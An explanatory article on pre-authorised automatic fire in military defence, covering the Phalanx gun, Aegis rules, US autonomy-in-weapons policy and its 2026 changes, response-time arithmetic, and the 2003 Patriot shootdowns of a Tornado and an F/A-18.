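# Pre-authorised automated responses by AI systems in multi-party military and security deployments

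## What is a pre-authorised automated response?

A pre-authorised automated response is an action that a weapon or other defensive system takes by itself once certain conditions hold, under a permission that someone gave beforehand. No human approves the action at the time. The permission, or pre-authorisation, may cover force or another countermeasure, such as cutting a computer off from a network. Armed forces rely on these responses where an attack may leave only seconds to react. Commanders also pre-authorise pilots and gun crews, who then judge for themselves whether to fire, and much of the historical experience with pre-authorisation concerns such cases.

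A ship's close-in gun is the plainest example. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it can search for a target, evaluate and track it, fire, and check whether it destroyed the target, all without outside help. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator shoots. In automatic mode, the program selects the threat and fires, and the operator can only override it to break off the engagement. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, that such guns exist to respond faster than people can.

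Suppose a captain who expects an attack orders the gun switched to automatic, and a missile then appears. The captain, acting under orders from above, decided who or what may fire. Engineers decided years earlier which radar tracks would trigger the gun and how it would respond. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. The captain's decision is the only one of these made on board, and it is made before the missile appears.

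Both manual and automatic modes carry risks. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi pilot fired two missiles into the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. They were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. Switching earlier might not have been enough, since the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship had not turned so that the gun could fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that the Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed serious command deficiencies and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it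 properly.

### What a complete authorisation specifies

"The gun may fire automatically" is an incomplete authorisation. A complete one settles seven points, which the table below sets out for the ship's gun and for the air defence of a whole region. The regional column follows the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine under which the American services defend airspace together and with allies. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that a new edition of the doctrine appeared on 6 April 2023, so details may have changed.

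| Point to settle | Ship's gun in automatic | Air defence of a region |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The captain | The joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander |
| Against which targets | Incoming missiles and fast, low aircraft | Separate permissions for aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and missiles |
| Where | Within the gun's reach | Defined engagement zones, with specific permission needed to cross a border |
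| For how long | While the gun stays in automatic | A stated period or a phase of the campaign |
| By what means | One gun | Particular weapons, sometimes with limits on shots beyond visual range |
| On what evidence | A radar track that fits the program's criteria | Identification criteria that the commander approves beforehand |
| Who can withdraw it | The captain, or the operator for a single engagement | The commander who delegated it |

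The doctrine is most flexible about the evidence needed to identify an aircraft. Positive identification relies on physical signs, such as what an observer sees, how a transponder responds and where the aircraft came from. Procedural identification relies on whether the aircraft keeps to agreed routes, heights and times. An aircraft that does so counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile even if nobody has established what it is. Commanders choose how much certainty to require. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that if many aircraft and cruise missiles arrive together, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to settle for weaker identification and a higher risk of hitting friendly aircraft to keep even one attacker from getting through.

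Withdrawing a permission depends on communications. A firing unit that loses all contact with headquarters continues under the last rules it received, and its commander takes full responsibility for its fire. The commander can consider whether those rules still make sense, but an automated system in the same position would need an expiry time, or a default of holding fire, written into the permission from the start.

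American doctrine uses a phrase close to pre-authorisation. Planners are to "establish conditions for automatic permissions", alongside transfers of function between posts, so that the defence stays responsive. The passage is about commanders and fire units, so here too the permission may well go to people.

### Rules of engagement and the right to fire

Such an authorisation falls under the rules of engagement, which are a state's or alliance's orders on when, where, how and against what its forces may use force. In the American system, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set of rules, and commanders add measures for particular missions within the law of war and their superiors' rules. Self-defence is separate, as a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

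A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that has already begun. The doctrine defines hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force". A crew can observe an act but has to infer intent from behaviour, which can be hard, as it was for the crew of the Stark. Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly at the time, and Brindel said he could fire on one only if it showed hostile intent. His crew had followed the jet from 200 miles out and radioed it two warnings. Its flight looked ordinary because Iraqi pilots had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, according to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute. Sharp's inquiry still found the rules sufficient for the ship to defend herself. On that reading, the crew had permission to fire but did not recognise that the condition for it had been met. To automate the same rule, somebody would first have to define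 "hostile intent" in terms a sensor can measure, such as speed, height and heading.

Engagement authority is the right to order fire on a particular target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish it from identification authority, which is the right to label a contact friendly or hostile, and from commit authority, which is the right to prepare an engagement by sending up a fighter or having a battery track the target. A commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, so that no junior command escalates a conflict by accident. A pre-authorisation can therefore cover only the preparations for an engagement.

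The level of command that can authorise an engagement depends on the target. In the doctrine's example, the lowest-level short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries may engage ballistic missiles, and only a sector commander or higher may decide to engage enemy aircraft. Short flight times and the danger of killing a friendly crew would both explain this arrangement. The U.S. Air Force includes an air battle manager aboard a radar aircraft among those who can exercise a regional or sector commander's authority. By contrast, authority to fire the interceptors that protect the United States itself from long-range missiles originates with the President.

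Crews also work under a weapon control status, a standing order that the area air defence commander or a delegate declares for a given area and time. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on order. Crews may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

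### Who approves, who supervises

Debate about military AI usually sorts systems by the human's role. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes three categories. With a human in the loop, a system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it acts without that approval while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. A Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic mode, although an override is of doubtful use in an engagement that may last a few seconds.

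Air defence has a parallel scale for how independently crews act. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve every engagement. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in by exception. A crew conducts "autonomous operations" when it has lost contact with its superiors, whether or not its weapons are automated. A battery described as "autonomous" in a military record may therefore have had an officer deciding every shot.

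The Pentagon uses "autonomous" in yet another sense. Since January 2023 it has defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the newer text drops "human", though it still defines an operator as a person. The definition covers weapons with or without a supervising operator, so a forty-year-old Phalanx in automatic mode meets it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat autonomy as a spectrum and find no accepted test for when a weapon is fully autonomous.

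A single label for a whole system can also hide which steps are automated. Patriot missile batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system can identify contacts automatically, and a person may still give the order to fire, relying on the machine's identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that automatic identification saves time in a crowded sky but can lead to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft, or shield an enemy from attack. A high volume of targets can also weaken human review. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which uses AI to find targets in drone and camera footage, can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 70 an hour around the clock. People validate the targets, but according to the article in The Cipher Brief, tired analysts are unlikely to be able to re-examine so many meaningfully.

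A system that fires on its own carries out a decision that a commander made earlier, in more general terms. The commander, not the machine, holds engagement authority. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite assigns authority, responsibility and accountability to commanders.

### Hand-written rules and machine learning

The Phalanx entered service before modern machine learning, and its program follows rules that engineers wrote. Air defenders also follow written rules when they sort contacts with an identification matrix, a logic tree that labels each contact "friendly", "hostile", "neutral" or "unknown". With machine learning, engineers instead train a model on many examples, and the training produces the model's criteria as numerical settings that nobody can read as a rule. Here, an AI-enabled system is one in which machine learning does part of the detecting, classifying,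 recommending or acting. Other definitions are looser. Hepworth and colleagues adopt "the automation of cognition", which might also include the Phalanx.

Whether a system learns is separate from whether a human approves its actions. Avengers uses AI but leaves the decision to strike to people, while the Phalanx can fire without approval, following fixed rules. Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone built to destroy Russian drones, also needs no approval for each interception and follows rules of engagement set in advance.

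Machine learning changes what the person who signs the authorisation can know. An officer can inspect a written trigger and object to it. If a trained model supplies the trigger, the officer in effect permits fire on anything the model classifies as a hostile drone, and has to rely on test results that may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense asks for proof of performance "under realistic conditions" for both older automated weapons and AI-enabled ones. Written rules don't guarantee correct identification either. Brindel's crew distrusted automatic mode because a harmless aircraft could meet the gun's criteria.

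### When several parties are involved

The discussion so far has assumed that one state owns the weapon and the sensor and makes the decision. Allies often place forces under one commander, and each may attach national caveats, which are limits on what its own forces may do. An authorisation may then cover some of the commander's units and not others, even if the national rules themselves do not conflict. Because missile defence leaves little time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise having international agreements in place before they are needed.

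When forces are stationed in another country, the host government's consent matters as well as their own government's. The host's borders and air traffic control constrain the guest forces, and its concerns may even keep their radars from transmitting before fighting starts. The local officers the guests deal with may lack the authority to speak for their government on rules of engagement.

When states share sensors, one state may fire a weapon based on evidence that another gathered. American doctrine uses the term "engage on remote" for launching a weapon and completing the engagement with another unit's tracking data. If that unit belongs to another country, the state that fires may be unable to check the data.

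When a private company supplies the system, engineering decisions made outside the chain of command affect what the authorisation covers. Raytheon makes the Phalanx, for example, and the current version can engage helicopters, drones and small fast boats as well as missiles. An upgrade that adds new types of target could widen a captain's standing permission to "engage automatically" even if its wording stays the same.

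Rivals whose systems interact have no common commander and no agreed rules, so one side's automated response may trigger the other's.

### Identification and attribution

Identification means deciding what an object or event is, and attribution means deciding who is behind it. Aboard the Stark, a lookout identified an incoming missile by eye seconds before it struck. Identifying the exact type took longer. Three days later, Brindel could say only that remnants of one missile came from a French-made Exocet, and analysts disagreed about the other.

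The Americans knew that an Iraqi aircraft had fired, but it was harder to establish whether the pilot had meant to hit an American ship, because he had ostensibly mistaken it for an Iranian vessel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, the two governments were still disputing weeks later where the ship and the aircraft had been. Iraq said the frigate had been inside a war zone that Iran had declared, while American officials said it had been nearly 20 miles outside.

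The Phalanx would not have needed an answer to any of that. To shoot down a missile, a system has to establish only that the object is a missile and is heading for the ship. A permission to strike back at whoever sent it could not be used until the sender had been identified.

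## When do armed forces already let a machine respond without asking?

Armed forces most readily let a machine fire by itself when a missile is about to hit the ship or base it defends. They have done so for more than forty years, mostly with weapons that follow hand-written rules. An officer usually still decides whether to fire on crewed aircraft or strike back. A major reason for the difference is that an incoming missile leaves fewer seconds to respond.

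### From first detection to last shot

A defensive system goes through seven steps between detecting an object and ceasing fire. At each step it makes a calculation within limits that people have already set.

| Step | What the machine works out | What people chose beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether a radar echo stands out from the background | How faint an echo should count, since a more sensitive setting also raises more false alarms |
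| Track | Whether successive echoes come from one object, and its speed, height and heading | How many echoes make a reliable track |
| Classify | What the object probably is | The identification criteria |
| Rank threats | Which object will arrive first and what it would hit | What matters most to defend |
| Assign a weapon | Which gun or launcher can reach the object in time | Which weapons the machine may use |
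| Fire | Whether every condition holds at that moment | Whether the permission to fire is in force |
| Assess | Whether the object has broken up or turned away | How many further shots to allow |

If the machine mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, as Patriot batteries did over Iraq in 2003, it can carry out every later step correctly and still kill the crew.

The Aegis combat system, which runs the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, lets a crew set many of its responses in advance by loading if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. In an invented example, a rule might tell Aegis to fire two missiles at a track if it gives no friendly transponder reply, flies below 50 metres at more than 250 metres a second and will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship. Other rules have milder results, such as alerting an operator or labelling a track. The captain can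 load a rule and leave it inactive until the ship enters dangerous waters. A ship near busy air routes can use stricter conditions than one in mid-ocean.

Such a rule is a written pre-authorisation. An officer can read it, ask which harmless objects would also satisfy it, and change the numbers. The Phalanx gun gives its crew less choice. A single mount carries out all seven steps, and the crew mainly chooses between manual and automatic mode. But the gun engages only what is already close to the ship, so it could hit fewer things by mistake.

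### How much time a person has

Time to arrival is distance divided by speed. The figures in this table are illustrative and based on an assumed 30 seconds for an operator to examine one object and decide.

| Threat | Seen at | Speed | Arrives in | Decisions one operator can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 2 |
| Faster missile | 25 km | 850 m/s | 29 seconds | 0 |
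| Drone | 50 km | 50 m/s | 1,000 seconds | 33 |

The real margin is smaller, because the defender has to hit the missile before it arrives. Suppose an interceptor must meet it 5 kilometres from the ship and takes 5 seconds to get there. The defender then has about 62 seconds before it must launch against the slower missile, and about 18 against the faster one. A practised operator could press a button within 18 seconds but could hardly question whether the track was right.

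An operator who sees a single drone at 50 kilometres has nearly 17 minutes before it arrives, enough to study a camera image, telephone a neighbouring country's air traffic controllers or send an aircraft to look. But if the radar picks up 33 drones at once, one operator has just enough time to deal with them all, and a raid of 100 would need four operators.

When drones arrive one after another, one operator can keep up indefinitely if they come every 30 seconds. If they come every 20 seconds, a queue builds up, and by about the hundredth drone the wait for a decision is longer than the 1,000 seconds of warning.

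Besides using automatic fire, commanders can deal with the shortage of time by adding operators or placing sensors further forward. Detecting the slower missile at 50 kilometres doubles the warning to 167 seconds. But even a slow, small drone arrives in a minute if the radar finds it only 3 kilometres away.

The case for automatic fire is therefore strong against missiles, rockets and shells that appear late and move fast, and against raids too large for the crew to examine, but weak against a lone drone seen far off and against most crewed aircraft. The Stark's crew tracked the Iraqi jet from 200 miles out, a distance that takes more than 20 minutes to cover at 250 metres a second. They had time to respond but misjudged what the pilot meant to do, and firing faster would not have corrected that mistake. Retaliation can usually wait until the defence has dealt with the missile.

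A commander can make permission to fire automatically depend on the operators' workload. For example, a system might fire at drones without approval only while there are more tracks awaiting a decision than the operators can examine, and require approval again once the queue clears.

### The American rule and its exemption

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapons. It doesn't fix when they must exercise that judgment, so a captain's decision to switch a gun to automatic may be enough. Officials and commentators often cite the directive as requiring a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025), who headed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when the 2023 edition came out, calls that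 a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him telling reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

The directive requires senior review of autonomous weapons rather than banning them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is needed before forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

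At the development stage, the officials verify that the design will keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intends. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. They also check whether the targeting logic and the plans for using the weapon account for the risk to anything that is not a target. Their requirements before fielding include results from tests under realistic conditions against an enemy's possible countermeasures, a completed legal review, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or environment requires a new review.

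Many existing defensive weapons can skip this process. The Department of Defense exempts a weapon from senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises it and can stop it;
- it selects and engages "materiel", meaning equipment and not people;
- it is for local defence of an installation with personnel or of a platform with people on board;
- it intercepts attacks that are time-critical or that threaten to saturate the defence.

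A Phalanx on a crewed warship meets all of these conditions. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, whatever the type of attack. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition process.

The conditions match the arithmetic well, since they single out attacks that are too fast or too numerous, but they are broader than they first appear. "Local defence" includes networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the installation it protects. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "materiel" and does not itself exclude an aircraft with people aboard. Supervision means that the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". With 18 seconds to spare, an operator may be able to stop a gun that keeps firing at the wrong target, but probably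 can't prevent its first burst.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. These engage only targets that an operator has selected, though the machine may find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets and time the shot. An operator may select a group together, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. One decision could therefore cover a formation of forty drones, which eases the saturation problem while keeping selection with a human. Permission to attack every drone of a certain model would not count as selecting a target, because the directive treats a type of target as too general.

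Some critics think this line is too permissive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software chain that finds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring extra oversight wherever machine learning is necessary to a system and contributes to a decision to use lethal force, even if only as advice. The drone example gives the critics some support, because an operator with 30 seconds per object depends heavily on how the software has ranked and labelled it.

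The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often the review happens. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process (*Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Later in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

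### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. The memo announced an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

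The human-judgment requirement seems to have survived in the directive that governs weapons programmes, even if the strategy memo left it out. Such a memo can change priorities without amending the directive, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update.

The strategy had a clearer effect on suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a new policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March. If vendors can't set their own limits, the limits on an automated response have to come from the law, the directive and the commander's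 conditions.

President Trump then ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

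One weakness of standing permissions is that a contractor's upgrade can change what "engage automatically" covers. The memorandum addresses this by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone would still have to tell the officer whose permission covers the system about the change.

US Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the pace in a letter to the Pentagon. He asked whether anyone had studied how the changes might raise the risk of friendly fire. He also argued that adversaries have a reason to cause an incident abroad by manipulating hastily fielded systems, because it could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. His argument matters especially for shared defences, since an attacker could damage an alliance by tricking its weapons without defeating them.

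Auditors have found gaps in how the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reported that officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo, are not binding. The answers about monitoring are still worrying for automatic fire, because nobody approves the individual shots and a fault may come to light only if someone is checking the system's record.

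### Other countries' wording

Britain, NATO and Australia also use phrases that leave the amount of human involvement open. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists several of them. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" under a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, and its wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Australia was not one of them, and The Cove describes its position there as permissive in form.

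Reports that Britain may relax its rule remain unconfirmed. The published wording already gives ministers considerable discretion, because "appropriate" oversight could mean that a person approves every shot at a crewed aircraft but only supervises an automatic gun that fires at missiles. Changing that wording might matter less than the unpublished orders on when a ship's captain should switch the gun to automatic.

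Few of the proposals for stricter control would clearly rule out a close-in gun aimed at missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people. S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* reports that, for autonomous weapons generally, the committee calls for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The ban would not cover the gun, so the dispute would be about whether a person can intervene in time. Some NATO members, Germany and the United States in particular, interpret these phrases differently, so members that agree on the wording may still disagree about how to use a weapon they share.

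### Consenting before the event

When a system must respond too quickly for anyone to deliberate, a person has to make the decision in advance. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* proposes a way to do this, modelled on the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander authorises a system's future actions and takes responsibility for them.

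Devitt argues that soldiers and pilots can train to react quickly, but nobody can speed up careful moral and legal reasoning very much. Medicine provides a precedent for doing that reasoning in advance, because a decision made at one time can validly direct what others do later, even with a life at stake. In her account, the person who signs is morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the relevant facts and are able to judge them. A commander who received partial information to suit somebody else's agenda has not really consented.

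The value of the signature therefore depends on the quality of the preparation. In medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient had sustained conversations with experts. The military equivalent would be simulation. Commanders would watch a fast system's decisions slowed down enough to follow each one, then write down what the system may and must not do.

Devitt concedes that advance directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, but there is a lot of evidence that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients and doctors struggle to discuss all the possibilities beforehand. She warns that anyone planning for autonomous systems in war should take this evidence seriously. But she argues that machines are easier to hold to a directive than people are, because designers can limit a system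 to a few functions and it will not revise or depart from what the commander authorised.

A ship's gun can shoot down a missile no matter who fired it, so the captain mainly has to ask what else could look like a missile heading for the ship, such as a friendly jet on a low pass. Crews and engineers can test for this in advance. The circumstances covered by a rule such as "respond to hostile intent" would be much harder to foresee, because their meaning depends on politics and on what both sides have done that week.

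Pre-authorising a weapon also differs from a patient's advance directive in two ways. First, doctors and relatives interpret the directive at the bedside and can notice that it does not fit the case, while a machine applies its conditions as written. The medical failures therefore happened despite a safeguard that an automated weapon lacks. The Pentagon's requirement that a system break off or ask an operator replaces part of that safeguard, but only when the system can detect that it has exceeded its limits. Second, patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, while a commander consents on behalf of airline passengers, allied pilots and neighbouring states without their agreement. Devitt argues that commanders do put themselves at risk, because they are legally exposed and may suffer moral injury. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not give anyone else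 a say in the decision.

Machine learning weakens the claim that the system will do only what the commander agreed to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert, and a model's performance can degrade after deployment without its operators noticing. A captain who relies on such a model cannot be sure which tracks will appear or how the system will respond to them. An advance authorisation would have to lapse whenever the software or operating region changed, and could resume only after the commander had rehearsed with the system again.

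## Why have coalition air defences shot down their own side's aircraft?

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot, a ground-based missile system, had classified both jets as incoming missiles. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose crews all survived. Press reports say a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible, but no official account has confirmed this.

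### The Tornado

The best account of the first loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

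The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

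Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's equipment had also failed. Ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. An encrypted reply would have prevented the launch, but investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

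The crew contributed to the shootdown by believing the classification. The US Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but not Iraq's in particular, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may lose its radar and be killed, so few soldiers would delay when their doctrine discouraged it. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules, and that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

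There were also failures between units and between allies. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which the Board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Board used "autonomous" to describe this isolation. Soldiers launched the missile, although Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, an article on an air-defence blog, states that the Patriot "engaged autonomously".

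The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its poor communications links may have been the reason. Having the codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have stopped the aircraft from responding in either mode.

Planning was another weak point. The Tornado kept to the published heights and speeds for returning aircraft, but the procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions or range. The headquarters coordinating the airspace was in Saudi Arabia, while the command in charge of the Army's batteries was in Kuwait. There were procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but they were no help to a crew who believed theirs was working.

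Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The permission to fire therefore excluded the Tornado. This did not protect the crew, because a limit on types of target depends on correct classification, and the computer had classified the aircraft as a type that the permission covered.

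### The F/A-18

On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had identified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not settle whether an operator or the software gave the final command to fire.

The blog Norsk Luftvern gives a fuller account, in which one battery reported a ballistic missile, a second separately reached the same conclusion, and the command centre became more confident as a result. This account may be unreliable, because the blog also says the Tornado was outside its safe corridor, while the Board of Inquiry found that the crew had followed the published procedures.

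If the blog is right about the two batteries, the command centre probably gave their agreement too much weight. Suppose each battery mislabels one such aircraft in a thousand. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong once in a million cases. But two batteries that run the same software and watch the same flight path are likely to make the same mistake. If the second repeats the first's error nine times out of ten, both are wrong about once in 1,100 cases, so the second report adds almost no evidence.

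Despite these losses, the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, intercepting eight and probably the ninth. Turning off the automation might have saved three aviators but let some of those missiles through, so the panel recommended changing how crews used it.

In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

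### What allies need to recognise each other

An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is poor evidence that it is hostile, even though a correct reply is good evidence that it is friendly. Its transponder may be broken or switched off, or one side may have the wrong codes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined. If only one in a hundred had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine threatening ballistic missiles. Mode 4, the encrypted mode in use at the time, in fact performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

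Both ends of the exchange need the same codes at the same time. Western forces change their codes on a timetable (The Aviationist, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026), so a coalition has to get each new set to every aircraft and battery before the set takes effect, including a battery whose communications equipment is still at sea. Each government also has to be willing to share codes with its allies.

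Flight plans allow procedural identification even when a transponder is silent, but only if planners know where the batteries are and the batteries receive the plans. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors as an added protection. A corridor can't protect an aircraft that damage or bad weather forces out of it, and an enemy who learns the route might use it.

A common air picture lets a battery use what other radars have already established. Suppose a radar plane has followed a Tornado since take-off and labelled it friendly. The battery's computer must receive that track and match it to the object on its own radar. If the match fails, the Tornado may appear on the battery's screen as a new, unidentified object. In 2003 even the American systems were far from sharing tracks like this, and the Defense Science Board described a Patriot battery on the battlefield as potentially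 "very much alone".

The risk of shooting down friendly aircraft grows when each ally buys its own equipment. Norsk Luftvern notes that the Gulf states assembled their air defences through separate programmes and from several suppliers, who rarely designed them to produce a single shared picture of the airspace. A state can reduce the risk by testing its batteries with its allies' actual aircraft before a crisis, including aircraft with their transponders switched off.

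### Why operators believe the classification

Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. That trust becomes dangerous when most objects in the sky are friendly, even if the software is just as accurate.

For example, a computer might recognise every missile but mistake one friendly aircraft in a hundred for a missile. In a raid of 100 missiles with ten friendly aircraft nearby, almost all of its missile reports would be correct. But in 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, the same computer would raise about 40 false alarms for every real missile.

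Patriot did far better than that, with two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties. But the panel's summary lists eleven targets, nine missiles and two friendly jets, so nearly one in five was friendly. An operator who knows only that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile may not realise how likely a particular alarm is to be false.

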